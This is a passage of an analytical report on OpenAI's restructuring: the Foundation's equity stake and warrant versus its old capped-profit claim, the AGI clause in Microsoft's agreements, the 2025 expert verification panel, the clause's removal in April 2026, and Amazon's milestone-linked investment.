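| $3 trillion | $2.7 trillion | nothing | $780 billion | $780 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $5.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $3.1 trillion |

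Under the old structure, the nonprofit was entitled to every further dollar once investors reached their caps. It gave up that claim in return for 26 cents of every dollar, starting with the first. Its share would rise to 36 cents of each dollar above $5 trillion if the guess about the warrant is right. To restore the old claim in the largest outcomes, the warrant would have had to cover the other 74% of the value above its threshold.

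### Did the public lose by the exchange?

The blogger thezvi, in a headline, called the deal potentially the largest theft in human history. The low figure for the total caps gives some support to this view. If OpenAI was worth $500 billion and the caps came to $275 billion, the value above the caps was $225 billion, and the Foundation accepted shares worth $95 billion less than that.

The more uncertain AGI's profits are, the wider the gap and the more the nonprofit gave up. A valuation of $500 billion is an average over very different futures. Suppose OpenAI had an even chance of paying out $1 trillion or nothing. The average would still be $500 billion, and a 26% stake would still be worth $130 billion. But the excess claim would pay $725 billion in the good case and nothing in the bad one, for an average of about $363 billion.

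Not For Private Gain reasonably proposed comparing the new stake and warrant with the expected value of the old claims, using the financial projections that OpenAI showed its investors. It described the new package as unlikely to be worth as much as the old claims, in which case the exchange was "a loss for the public". But the calculation was impossible because OpenAI had disclosed neither the current caps nor the terms of the warrant.

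OpenAI defended the change by saying that the nonprofit would have money it could use soon. Taylor (2025), the board's chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The nonprofit had begun 2025 with about $14 million. Its claim on returns above the caps had never paid anything and, with the caps rising by 20% a year, might never have. If the company also needed ordinary shares to raise enough money to compete, keeping the old structure might have left the nonprofit with a large claim on a company that had fallen behind. Even Not For Private Gain acknowledged in 2026 that the new stake would let the nonprofit start spending sooner.

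The nonprofit's new stake is safer than its old claim, but its value is far from certain. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, according to accounts obtained by Zitron (*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*). A company with such losses pays no dividends, so the Foundation has to sell shares to turn its stake into large grants.

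The exchange looks good for the public if OpenAI is an ordinary success, or even a very large one that takes decades to pay its investors, but bad if OpenAI earns trillions quickly. The 2019 cap was written for the second case, when the public might also need the money most because so many people could lose their incomes to AI.

### The stake by December 2026

At the end of 2025, the Foundation's shares were worth about $140.2 billion. With the warrant, its holdings came to $167 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation.

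In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money and $852 billion after it, according to Stocktwits. If the Foundation still held 26% beforehand and bought none of the new shares, its share fell to about 22.3%. Its stake was worth about $190 billion both before (26% of $730 billion) and after (22.3% of $852 billion), but its share of all future growth fell. New investors would have weakened the old claim differently, by bringing new caps that increased C.

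The Foundation's stake could shrink further. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies give the US government 5% of their equity, and Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had not ruled out using the Foundation's shares for this.

So far the Foundation has spent only a small part of its wealth. It made about $41 million in grants in 2025. The Chinese news report *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (凤凰网, 2026) says that by December 2026 it had approved $1 billion over eight months and paid out several hundred million. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but gave no timetable. US law requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets a year, which would be nearly $10 billion here, but the Foundation is exempt because it is a public charity.

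In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit and his demand for $150 billion (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict left the recapitalization in place.

OpenAI then moved toward selling shares to the public. In June it confidentially filed a draft prospectus with the US securities regulator but had not decided when to list, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). By September the press was reporting a listing in 2027 or sooner. A listing would make it much easier for the Foundation to sell shares and fund grants.

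Selling or giving away shares would not directly reduce the Foundation's power to appoint directors, which comes from a separate class of stock, but it would make it easier for other shareholders to remove those directors. Removal takes a two-thirds vote and is limited to a third of the board in any twelve months. When the Foundation held 26% of the votes, removing a director over its opposition required about 90% of the remaining votes. At 22.3% it requires 86%, and at 10% it would require 74%.

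## The AGI clause in Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI (2019 to mid-2025)

### What the license left out

Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July 2019 bought a capped return and a commercial license to OpenAI technology that did not extend to AGI. Brockman wrote in the announcement that building a product was the obvious way to cover costs, "but that would mean changing our focus". To pay for computing, OpenAI would instead license some of its pre-AGI technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it.

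OpenAI kept some discretion even over those earlier technologies. In *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, Brockman told Kahn (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any of them, and would refuse if a license conflicted with its mission. That freedom shrank as Microsoft invested more. In 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive license to the language model GPT-3. Luciano-Adams reports that the 2023 agreement gave Microsoft exclusive rights to commercialize OpenAI's intellectual property and the right to place 20 of its own engineers inside OpenAI, about one in ten of the engineers there. The exception for AGI became more valuable to OpenAI as Microsoft gained rights to more of its earlier technology.

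The 2019 agreement stayed secret until Musk's lawsuit, when it became a 36-page trial exhibit. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition of AGI, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter's definition is the same except that it says "systems", and the difference could matter a good deal. A few dozen specialized AIs, one better than humans at programming, another at accounting and so on, might together outperform humans at most economically valuable work. As a group they would arguably meet the Charter's definition, but no single one would meet the contract's.

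Brockman's public announcement of the deal had described AGI in yet another way, as a system that masters more fields than any one human, like a tool with the skills of "Curie, Turing, and Bach". An AI could meet this description and still do less than half of the world's paid work.

OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. Kahn reported in 2019 that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on that board but had not taken it, and Microsoft still had no seat in November 2023. This arrangement seems not to have worried people much in 2019, when, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, "everyone laughed at" the clause.

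### The day of a declaration

The table shows what would have happened if the board had declared AGI in the spring of 2025. It uses the harshest reading for Microsoft, in which the 2019 exclusion still applied in full.

| What Microsoft had | After a declaration |
|---|---|
| License to models OpenAI had already built | Continues |
| License to new models | Does not cover the AGI system or its successors |
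| 20% of OpenAI's revenue | Probably nothing from AGI products |
| Capped return of up to $92 billion, before yearly increases | Still owed, though perhaps not out of AGI profits |
| Approval rights over changes to OpenAI's structure | No reported change |
| A ban on developing its own AGI until 2030 | No reported change |

Keeping the old models would have been of little use to Microsoft, because customers would soon have wanted the new one. Microsoft had built GitHub Copilot and many other products on OpenAI's technology. The ban, which the Wall Street Journal reported from unnamed sources, would have stopped it from developing a replacement.

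A declaration of AGI would have freed OpenAI to sell it through any cloud company or keep it off the market. OpenAI could also have kept the 20% of revenue it paid Microsoft. On 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion, that share comes to $2.6 billion, only an eighth of that year's operating loss. Most of the gain would have come from future products. OpenAI would still have depended on Microsoft, since much of its computing ran on Azure and it needed Microsoft's consent to restructure.

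Accounts conflict on how much of the 2019 exclusion survived the 2023 agreement. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, said in court that the 2023 terms extended Microsoft's access to AGI. But Nishant and Gomes (2025), in *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports*, say that Microsoft's access to AGI would be void. GeekWire, which went through more than 200 court documents, writes that a declaration of AGI would have cut Microsoft off from future models.

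Perhaps, after 2023, AGI would have ended only Microsoft's exclusive rights and left it with ordinary access until 2030. The Decoder's description of the 2023 terms fits this, because it mentions only exclusive rights. If so, Microsoft would have lost much less than most press coverage implied. It could have kept using OpenAI's best models, but Amazon and Google could have sold them too.

Outlook Business' *Microsoft Talks Deeper Tech Collaboration as OpenAI Eyes Google, Oracle Backing*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Microsoft was negotiating in mid-2025 to keep its access after AGI, which is a difficulty for this reading. But Microsoft may simply have wanted access for longer, since The Decoder says it was also trying to extend its rights past 2030.

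### Levine's check in the mail

The best-known description of such a day is a joke that Matt Levine wrote in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had fired Altman (quoted in Willison, 2023). In it, OpenAI has built a benevolent superintelligence. OpenAI's new chief executive and directors mail the investors a check for the most the caps allow, say goodbye and go back to helping humanity. The investors wail, but they agreed to these terms and have no legal recourse. Soon capitalism ends and nobody needs any Microsoft products.

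Microsoft would have received $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion it invested, and nothing more even if OpenAI then went on to earn $10 trillion. Part of the story's joke is that its investors are wailing over a very good investment.

Investors could do worse than in Levine's version, where they receive everything the caps allowed. Nothing reported about the AGI clause required OpenAI to pay anyone before declaring AGI. Hays raised the possibility that investors would get no return at all from AGI, reasoning that AGI fell outside OpenAI's licenses and so outside its deals with investors. The exclusion from the license doesn't by itself imply this, because a partner can have a claim on a company's profits without any right to use its technology. Microsoft had both a claim on OpenAI's profits and a license to its technology. But OpenAI had not promised investors much. It wrote in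 2019 that it hoped to work out how to create a long-term return "only once we've created safe AGI".

This account also assumes that the board could enforce such a decision. On November 21, the day after Willison posted the passage, OpenAI's board agreed to take Altman back. Microsoft had offered jobs to him and to everyone who might leave with him, and Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to fire him, later testified that the offer "changed the calculus". If the board had declared AGI against Microsoft's wishes, it would have faced the same employees, many of whom held stakes in the company, and Microsoft would again have been rich enough and ready to hire them.

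Microsoft also influenced who would decide in future whether to cut it off. Taylor, who now chairs OpenAI's board, said the outgoing directors had technically appointed the new ones, but Nadella acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some candidates and approved others.

### Keeping AGI from a single company

OpenAI insisted on the clause, according to the Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. The Decoder reports that its original purpose was to prevent a world-changing technology from ending up with one profit-driven company. This reasoning is strong, though limited. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argues that OpenAI had a legally enforceable duty to restrict investors' claims for the public's sake. Licensing AGI to Microsoft in advance for $1 billion would have meant selling the technology that OpenAI existed to safeguard.

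But the clause took away Microsoft's rights to AGI without giving them to anyone else, so AGI would have stayed with OpenAI, which was also a company. No reported term of the clause required OpenAI to publish the system, share it with governments or license it to competitors. The nonprofit would have been free to do those things, but it might not have done them. People who trusted the nonprofit's board therefore had a good reason to want the clause, while those who thought commercial pressure already ran OpenAI could see it as only deciding which of two companies would profit.

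The defense is also weaker for the years after 2023. If Molo was right that Microsoft's access by then included AGI, the clause no longer kept Microsoft from getting the most powerful systems. At most, it could have stopped Microsoft from being the only outside company to have them. That would still matter, because one seller of AGI could charge far more than three sellers could.

### AGI as $100 billion in profits

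The 2023 agreement added a second test, which The Decoder calls "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits investors were entitled to under the caps on their returns. The Information, which reported the definition in December 2024, put the total at about $100 billion. Microsoft's share was $93 billion according to The Deep View, or $92 billion according to Microsoft's own memo.

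Defining intelligence by profit, which many people found absurd, makes more sense as a commercial term. Microsoft's exclusive rights protected its investment, much as a mortgage protects a bank, and that protection was arguably no longer needed once OpenAI could pay Microsoft everything it was due. The weakness of this test is that Microsoft would have given up its protection when OpenAI became able to repay, whereas a bank keeps its mortgage until the borrower has repaid the loan.

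It mattered a great deal whether OpenAI had to earn the $100 billion or only be able to earn it. In December 2024 OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, and its agreement with Microsoft ran through 2030. If it had to earn the money first, it would have had about two years, and Microsoft's rights would almost certainly have outlasted the contract. The first reports were easy to read as requiring this, and The Decoder concluded that reaching the threshold could take many years. The Decoder later reported that the AI did not need to have generated the profits. On those terms, OpenAI could have met the test with a sufficiently convincing forecast while still losing money.

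Such a forecast has to cover much more than the AI's capabilities. Suppose a new system saves OpenAI's customers $200 billion a year. If no rival has anything like it, OpenAI might keep 20% of that as profit, or $40 billion a year, and reach $100 billion in total profit in two and a half years. If three rivals release similar systems, OpenAI might keep 2%, or $4 billion a year, and need 25 years. The system is equally capable in both cases, but whether it counts as AGI depends on what competitors charge and how many years the forecast may cover.

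Microsoft had to approve the method for making this determination, whereas it had no say over the 2019 definition. It could have insisted on cautious assumptions about prices and a short horizon. Investors usually welcome forecasts of huge profits, but for Microsoft such a forecast would have been an argument for ending its exclusive rights. OpenAI was showing optimistic projections to potential funders and could have offered the same projections as evidence of AGI.

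The threshold also moved, because investors' caps were to rise by 20% a year from 2025. The Decoder noted in June 2025 that Microsoft's cap was already above $92 billion. If the whole $100 billion rose at that rate, it would reach $173 billion after three increases and $249 billion after five, before inflation. A system that only just qualified as AGI in 2024 could therefore have fallen below the threshold by 2027, even if it was no less capable.

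Even the starting figure of $100 billion is ambiguous. "The maximum total profits" to which the early investors were entitled could mean $100 billion in profits, or enough profit for those investors to receive $100 billion. The second reading nearly doubles the threshold because other holders shared in the payouts. OpenAI would have had to distribute nearly $180 billion before Microsoft collected its $92 billion. On either reading, OpenAI would have met the AGI threshold before the nonprofit's excess claim was worth anything, since that claim began only after more than $260 billion in payouts.

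### Declaring early, declaring late

OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft from a late declaration or none. In 2025 their leaders' views matched these interests. According to unnamed sources in OODAloop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get*, OpenAI's executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Nadella doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Both sides may have been sincere. Altman had been optimistic about AGI for years, though optimism also helps a founder raise money. But the contract gave each side a stake in the answer, which made their opinions poor evidence about AI. Even if OpenAI's board had honestly believed it had built AGI, declaring so would have looked like an attempt to get out of the deal.

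Nadella proposed a different test: whether the world economy was growing by 10% a year. With gross world product at about $120 trillion, that would add $12 trillion in a year, or 120 times the $100 billion in the contract. His test counts everyone's gains, not only OpenAI's profit, so AI could pass it while competition kept OpenAI below the contract's threshold. The more likely case, and the one Microsoft had to fear, was that OpenAI would show it could earn $100 billion while the world economy kept growing at its usual rate of about 3%.

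OpenAI could profit from the clause without ever using it. Suppose Microsoft valued access to AGI at $200 billion and saw a 10% chance that OpenAI would declare AGI before 2030 and win the resulting lawsuit. The clause's expected cost to Microsoft would then have been $20 billion, and Microsoft should have been willing to pay up to that much to remove it. OpenAI's actual plans would not have changed this amount as long as Microsoft was unsure of them.

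Carrying out the threat would have been much less attractive. A declaration would have started a legal fight with OpenAI's main supplier of computing, and customers could have tried the supposed AGI for themselves and ridiculed it. OpenAI would also have lost the threat as a means of bargaining. It probably did best by keeping a declaration plausible without making one.

### The dispute of 2025

By December 2024 the press was reporting that both companies were considering removing the clause as part of OpenAI's restructuring. Six months later, The Information reported that Microsoft wanted it removed and OpenAI was refusing. If both reports were right, OpenAI had been willing to give up the clause and was now holding out for better terms. That makes it hard to believe the company was defending a principle, although people inside it may well have disagreed with one another.

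Microsoft also had leverage, because OpenAI could not become a public benefit corporation without Microsoft's consent, as Microsoft executive Michael Wetter confirmed in a deposition. OpenAI also had a deadline, because some of the money SoftBank had promised depended on completing the change by the end of 2025. Outlook Business put the sum at $20 billion, while Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft reach an understanding over ongoing contract negotiations* put it at $10 billion. According to The Decoder, Microsoft threatened to wait, which would have left its existing rights to revenue and future profits intact.

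Each company could hurt the other, but Microsoft's threat was more believable because it only had to withhold a signature, which would have cost OpenAI billions of dollars on a known date. To carry out its own threat, OpenAI would have had to claim that it had achieved AGI, which many experts would have disputed.

The most striking reports from these months rely on unnamed sources. According to one, OpenAI considered declaring AGI once it had a coding agent, an AI that writes software with little supervision, that could outdo an advanced human programmer. Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI* refers to claims that OpenAI was "plotting" to do this. OpenAI may have discussed the idea without intending to act on it, and there is no public evidence that the idea reached the board.

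A coding agent would have been a weak case for AGI under the 2019 definition. The contract required one system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and programming is a small part of that work. OpenAI would have had to argue that an AI able to write any program could soon automate everything else, which is a prediction about later systems. The profit test would have suited a coding agent better. Software developers in the United States alone earn about $200 billion a year, so a product that did a large part of their work might plausibly make $100 billion over several years. But OpenAI needed Microsoft to approve the method for that test.

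The other report, published by Wired in June 2025, said that OpenAI had prepared but not published a paper setting out five levels of general AI capability, and that some people familiar with it thought it could complicate a declaration of AGI. The clause needed a single day on which AGI began, which is hard to identify on a scale that describes gradual progress. If OpenAI's researchers had placed its current models on a low level, Microsoft's lawyers would have quoted them. OpenAI denied that it had held the paper back to protect the partnership.

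Far less is on the record. In a joint statement to Reuters, quoted by Nishant and Gomes, the companies confirmed only that "talks are ongoing" and that both sides were optimistic. They did not mention AGI. The Decoder reported that one possible compromise was to replace AGI in the contract with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. That would have postponed the dispute without resolving it, because superintelligence is no easier to define and OpenAI would still have gained by announcing it early.

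The talks also had to settle what Microsoft would get for its capped claims, so it is almost impossible to say what the clause was worth in the end. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A low valuation helped Microsoft, since a claim of up to $92 billion is 52% of a company worth $177 billion but 26% of one worth $353 billion. On September 11 the companies signed a memorandum that gave Microsoft a 32.5% stake, before dilution by new investors. Part of that stake may have been compensation for concessions elsewhere, or Microsoft may have accepted a smaller stake in return for more secure access to AGI.

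The memorandum was not binding, and Tom's Hardware reported that the AGI clause remained unsettled. The companies had given themselves 45 days to agree on final terms. The agreement they signed on October 28 kept the clause and required an independent panel to check any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI.

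## The 2025 expert panel and the end of the AGI clause in 2026

### The October 2025 terms

The agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI signed on October 28, 2025 kept the AGI clause but removed the part Microsoft had most reason to fear, which would have cut off its access to OpenAI's newest models once AGI was declared. Microsoft's license to models and products now ran through 2032 and expressly included models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails that the companies did not describe. OpenAI had insisted in 2019 on keeping AGI out of Microsoft's license, but gave that up in this agreement, six months before the clause disappeared.

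OpenAI (2025) announced the terms as a short list and kept the contract private. The table shows what would have ended each main term. Other companies' software sends requests to OpenAI's models through the API, or application programming interface.

| Term | What would end it | After verified AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to models and products | AGI | OpenAI can license others too |
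| Azure as the only cloud for OpenAI's API | AGI | OpenAI can offer the API on any cloud |
| Revenue share paid by OpenAI to Microsoft | Verification by the panel | Ends |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Verification or 2030, whichever came first | Ends |
| Compute limits on any AGI that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's technology | Declaration by OpenAI | End |
| Microsoft's license to models and products | The end of 2032 | Continues, and includes new models |
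| Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI alone or with others | No end announced | Continues |
| OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services | No link to AGI announced | Continues |
| Microsoft's shares, about 27% of OpenAI | No link to AGI announced | Continue |

A verified declaration of AGI would still have been expensive for Microsoft, which was due 20% of OpenAI's revenue. If OpenAI was taking in $50 billion a year, each year of delay would have been worth $10 billion to Microsoft. But Microsoft could have kept selling products built on OpenAI's best models while it looked for a replacement.

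The exception was research, which OpenAI defined as its confidential methods for developing models and systems. It gave models meant only for internal use as an example. If OpenAI built an AI that could do the work of its own research staff and never sold it, Microsoft would have had some right to that system before verification and apparently none afterwards, even though an AGI used this way might be worth more than one that OpenAI rented out. The published wording is hard to apply, though, because OpenAI also listed model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) among the things Microsoft kept rights to.

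The announcement also tied different terms to different events. The revenue share lasted until the panel *verified* AGI, the compute limits lasted until OpenAI *declared* it, and Microsoft's exclusivity lasted simply "until" AGI. The contract may have been more precise. If it wasn't, and the panel took six months to decide, the companies could have spent those months arguing over whether Amazon could sell the new system. OpenAI was also to pay the revenue share over a longer period than before, and it did not explain whether the panel's verification of AGI would cancel payments already deferred.

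Microsoft, which had reportedly been barred from developing its own AGI until 2030, was now free to pursue it. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models had to stay under compute thresholds that the companies described only as "significantly larger" than the systems used to train leading models at the time. If the limit was ten times the largest existing training run, and the computing used for leading models grew fourfold a year, leading models would reach it after about 20 months.

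### What the companies left out about the panel

Under the published procedure, OpenAI would declare AGI, and an independent panel of experts would then verify the declaration or, presumably, refuse to. Nothing suggested that Microsoft could start the process, and Microsoft had little reason to do so.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out that the companies had given no clear definition of AGI, no criteria for the panel and no indication of who would sit on it. They also did not say who would choose the members, how certain the members had to be, how much access they would have to OpenAI's systems, or whether the losing side could appeal. It was also unclear whether OpenAI could make a second declaration a month after a refusal.

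The Decoder concluded that the companies with the most at stake were making the decision. This is a little unfair to the panel. Two companies with opposed interests can choose a fair judge, since each will veto anyone who seems to favor the other. A stronger objection is that nobody else had a say. OpenAI had justified the clause as a protection for the public, but the public had no way of knowing what the panel was supposed to decide.

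Who belonged on the panel depended on the missing definition of AGI. To apply the 2019 definition, the panel would have needed people who could test AI on a wide range of jobs. If the contract still used the 2023 test of about $100 billion in profits, AI researchers would have been poor judges, because the main uncertainties were prices and competition.

### How ordinary contracts use experts

Companies often ask an outside expert to settle a technical disagreement. Suppose the buyer of a business promises the seller another $20 million if next year's profit exceeds $10 million. The buyer's accountants calculate a profit of $9.8 million and the seller's calculate $10.4 million. The contract usually sends the question to an independent accounting firm, and may let a professional body pick the firm if the two sides cannot agree. It typically names the accounting rules, limits the firm to the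 disputed items and sets a deadline of some weeks. The firm's decision is normally final unless there has been fraud or an obvious error.

Lawyers call this expert determination. It is quicker and narrower than arbitration, in which a private judge hears both sides and can rule on what the contract means. The accounting firm decides only the accounting question.

Having an accountant settle a dispute works because another competent accountant, given the same books and the same rules, would arrive at nearly the same figure. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about AGI. Whether "most" work means most jobs or most wages also depends on what the parties agreed to, and expertise in neural networks does not help to answer that. If a panel had chosen one reading, the losing company's lawyers would have had a good argument that the panel had exceeded its authority.

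The contract may have dealt with this by specifying a test, such as a list of 1,000 tasks and a pass mark. The experts' job would then have been much more like the accountants'. The companies would have argued over what counts as AGI earlier, when they wrote the list.

Drug companies rely on a regulator instead. When a small biotechnology company licenses a drug to a large one, the contract often promises the small company a payment if a regulator approves the drug. The regulator decides for its own reasons and would make the decision even without the contract. No government body certifies AGI, so Microsoft and OpenAI had to create their own panel.

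### What a panel could and could not settle

A panel would have been good at catching a bluff. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly considered declaring AGI based on a coding agent. Experts with access to such a system could have asked it to audit a set of accounts and negotiate a contract, and might have rejected the claim within days. That would have taken away much of OpenAI's bargaining power. But a panel would also have helped OpenAI, because people are more likely to believe an honest declaration if outsiders have checked it.

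Close cases would have been much harder. Suppose the experts drew 1,000 tasks at random from the economy and the AI outperformed humans on 515 of them. The chance that it outperformed humans on more than half of all such tasks would then be roughly 83%. That would be enough to declare AGI if the panel only had to find it more likely than not, but not if the panel had to be 95% sure. The result could therefore have depended on the standard of proof, which the companies never published.

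If AI improves gradually, AGI would have no exact arrival date, and two careful panels could look at the same evidence and choose dates two years apart. If OpenAI's revenue had been $150 billion a year, that difference would have changed its payments to Microsoft by $60 billion. Choosing panel members would also have been awkward, because many of the people best qualified to judge a frontier AI system have worked for OpenAI, Microsoft or one of their competitors.

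The verdict would have bound only the two companies, but its effect would probably have been much wider. Journalists and governments would have been tempted to treat it as the official answer to whether AGI existed, even if the panel had only applied a commercial definition that no outsider had read.

### Unchanged in February, gone in April

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion in new funding, with Amazon as the largest investor. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same, but they still published neither.

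Most of the statement was about cloud computing. Azure would remain the only cloud for OpenAI's "stateless" API, in which a program sends a request and gets an answer, and the connection ends. OpenAI and Amazon were building a "stateful" service, which remembers earlier work and can continue it. Any stateless request arising from that collaboration would still have to run on Azure. The companies presented this as a clear division, but Microsoft considered legal action over whether the Amazon deal breached its contract, according to 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026), which summarizes Financial Times reporting.

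Two months after saying their terms were unchanged, the companies replaced them with an amended agreement, announced on April 27 (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its license to models and products through 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights. OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud, although they will normally appear first on Azure. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, now subject to a total cap, continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

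Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the share had been 20%. PPC Land noted that neither company had explained why the payments ended.

OpenAI thus immediately gained the freedom to sell anywhere, which a verified declaration of AGI would also have given it. In return, it gave up the chance to stop paying Microsoft early.

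The companies did not publish the cap. The Information reported that it was $38 billion, which Reuters could not immediately verify (*OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports*, Reuters, 2026). The Information also reported that OpenAI could have had to pay as much as $135 billion through 2030, so the cap would save it up to $97 billion.

At 20% of revenue, OpenAI reaches a $38 billion cap after $190 billion in sales, whereas $135 billion in payments would have required $675 billion. OpenAI would have done better under the October terms only if the panel had verified AGI before sales reached $190 billion. For a company with sales of $60 billion a year, that is a little over three years. (This assumes that the cap and the larger estimate count payments from the same date, which the $97 billion difference suggests.)

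Microsoft appears to have given up a great deal, though less than $97 billion. It no longer pays OpenAI a share of its Azure sales, and because it owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, it benefits from part of what OpenAI saves. It also earns far more from OpenAI as a customer than from the revenue share. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Four such quarters would exceed the cap, though much of that revenue presumably goes toward running data centers, whereas the revenue share is nearly all profit.

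The April announcement did not mention AGI or the panel. Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, Willison because of the phrase about "technology progress". They are almost certainly right about exclusivity and the revenue share. Microsoft's access to research methods is less clear. It was due to end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, and the companies did not say whether that had changed. If the amendment kept the old rule, the panel could still formally exist, with only this right left to decide. If it removed the panel, Microsoft can presumably see OpenAI's research until 2030 even if OpenAI builds AGI before then. The companies also did not mention the compute limits on Microsoft's own AGI, and they do not seem to have announced any changes since.

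### Amazon's $35 billion

Under Amazon's agreement with OpenAI, reaching a milestone would have released money instead of ending anyone's rights. Amazon promised $50 billion in February 2026. It paid $15 billion first and said the other $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met".

During negotiations, The Information cited three people involved in reporting that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public. After the round closed, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) described the conditions as a public listing or a technological milestone.

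The contract is public, but with the most interesting parts blacked out. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026) set out three ways in which Amazon could come to buy the remaining 50.9 million shares, at a price that works out to about $688 each:

- Amazon could buy some or all of them whenever it chose.
- If OpenAI sent a "Mandatory Funding Notice", Amazon had to buy all of them five business days later.
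- If OpenAI gave notice of a public listing, Amazon had to buy all of them within a few weeks of that notice or of the public filing.

The notice depended on a "Mandatory Funding Event", and Amazon redacted the definition. GeekWire reported that the commitment was due to expire at the end of 2028, or sooner if the two companies' collaboration agreement ended before then.

On the day of the announcement, CNBC (2026) asked Altman whether any of the new deals had AGI terms like Microsoft's. He said OpenAI was not doing new deals that "stop when AGI gets reached", because it now thought AGI was near. GeekWire took this as a signal that AGI was not the hidden milestone. But the report could still have been right even if Altman's answer was accurate, because a deal that pays out $35 billion when OpenAI reaches AGI does not stop at AGI.

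If the undisclosed event was AGI, OpenAI had a second reason to declare it. Between February and April 2026, a declaration might have brought in $35 billion from Amazon within days and, once the panel agreed, ended the payments to Microsoft. No public information shows whether Amazon would have had to accept OpenAI's declaration or could have waited for the panel's decision.

A declaration of AGI posed less risk to Amazon than to Microsoft. Amazon could already buy the shares at $688 whenever it liked, so an obligation to buy them would lose it money only if they were worth less than that. Real AGI would presumably have made them worth far more. The risk for Amazon was a declaration that investors did not believe, made when OpenAI was short of cash and its share price was falling.

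Amazon paid without waiting for either event. It invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the other $21.3 billion after the end of June, according to *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (Drecksler, 2026). The article cites a securities filing that did not identify any milestone. OpenAI had not gone public, and 金融界 states that it had met neither condition and that Amazon chose to pay early.

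The way Amazon paid supports this. A mandatory notice would normally have required it to buy all the remaining shares at once, whereas a voluntary purchase could be for any amount. Amazon bought them in at least two parts. This is not proof, because a mandatory purchase can also be split if the law allows only some of it to go ahead. But nothing public suggests that OpenAI told Amazon it had reached AGI.

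Paying early is slightly odd, because Amazon could have waited until 2028, or until a listing, and bought at the same price. According to 金融界, the Financial Times's sources said Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after the April deal between Microsoft and OpenAI let Amazon's cloud business sell OpenAI's models. The right to sell those models was worth more to Amazon than the option of waiting.

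### Why dates and sums replaced AGI

The difficulty of defining AGI well enough for a contract explains why both companies might have been glad to lose the clause, but not why they dropped it when they did, since the definition was no worse in April 2026 than it had been in 2019. In 2025, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", and Nadella had said that for a company to credit itself with an AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Their companies nevertheless signed the October agreement, which depended on the term, and reaffirmed it in February.

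OpenAI had also changed its view of AGI. In March 2025 it wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, but now saw the first AGI as one step in a series of increasingly useful systems. People who believe this should not want a contract that transfers billions of dollars at one point in the series. But the dates are a problem for this explanation too, because OpenAI published that view seven months before it agreed to the panel.

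Altman's own reason, that AGI now seemed close, is better. A contract might pay a partner $10 billion at the end of each year for seven years but stop when AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI is 2% a year, the partner can expect to collect about $65 billion of the possible $70 billion. If the chance is 30% a year, it can expect about $21 billion. An AGI clause takes away almost none of a deal's value while AGI seems remote, but it can take away most of it once people think AGI is near. New partners would insist on leaving the clause out, and Microsoft would have good reason to ask for the same.

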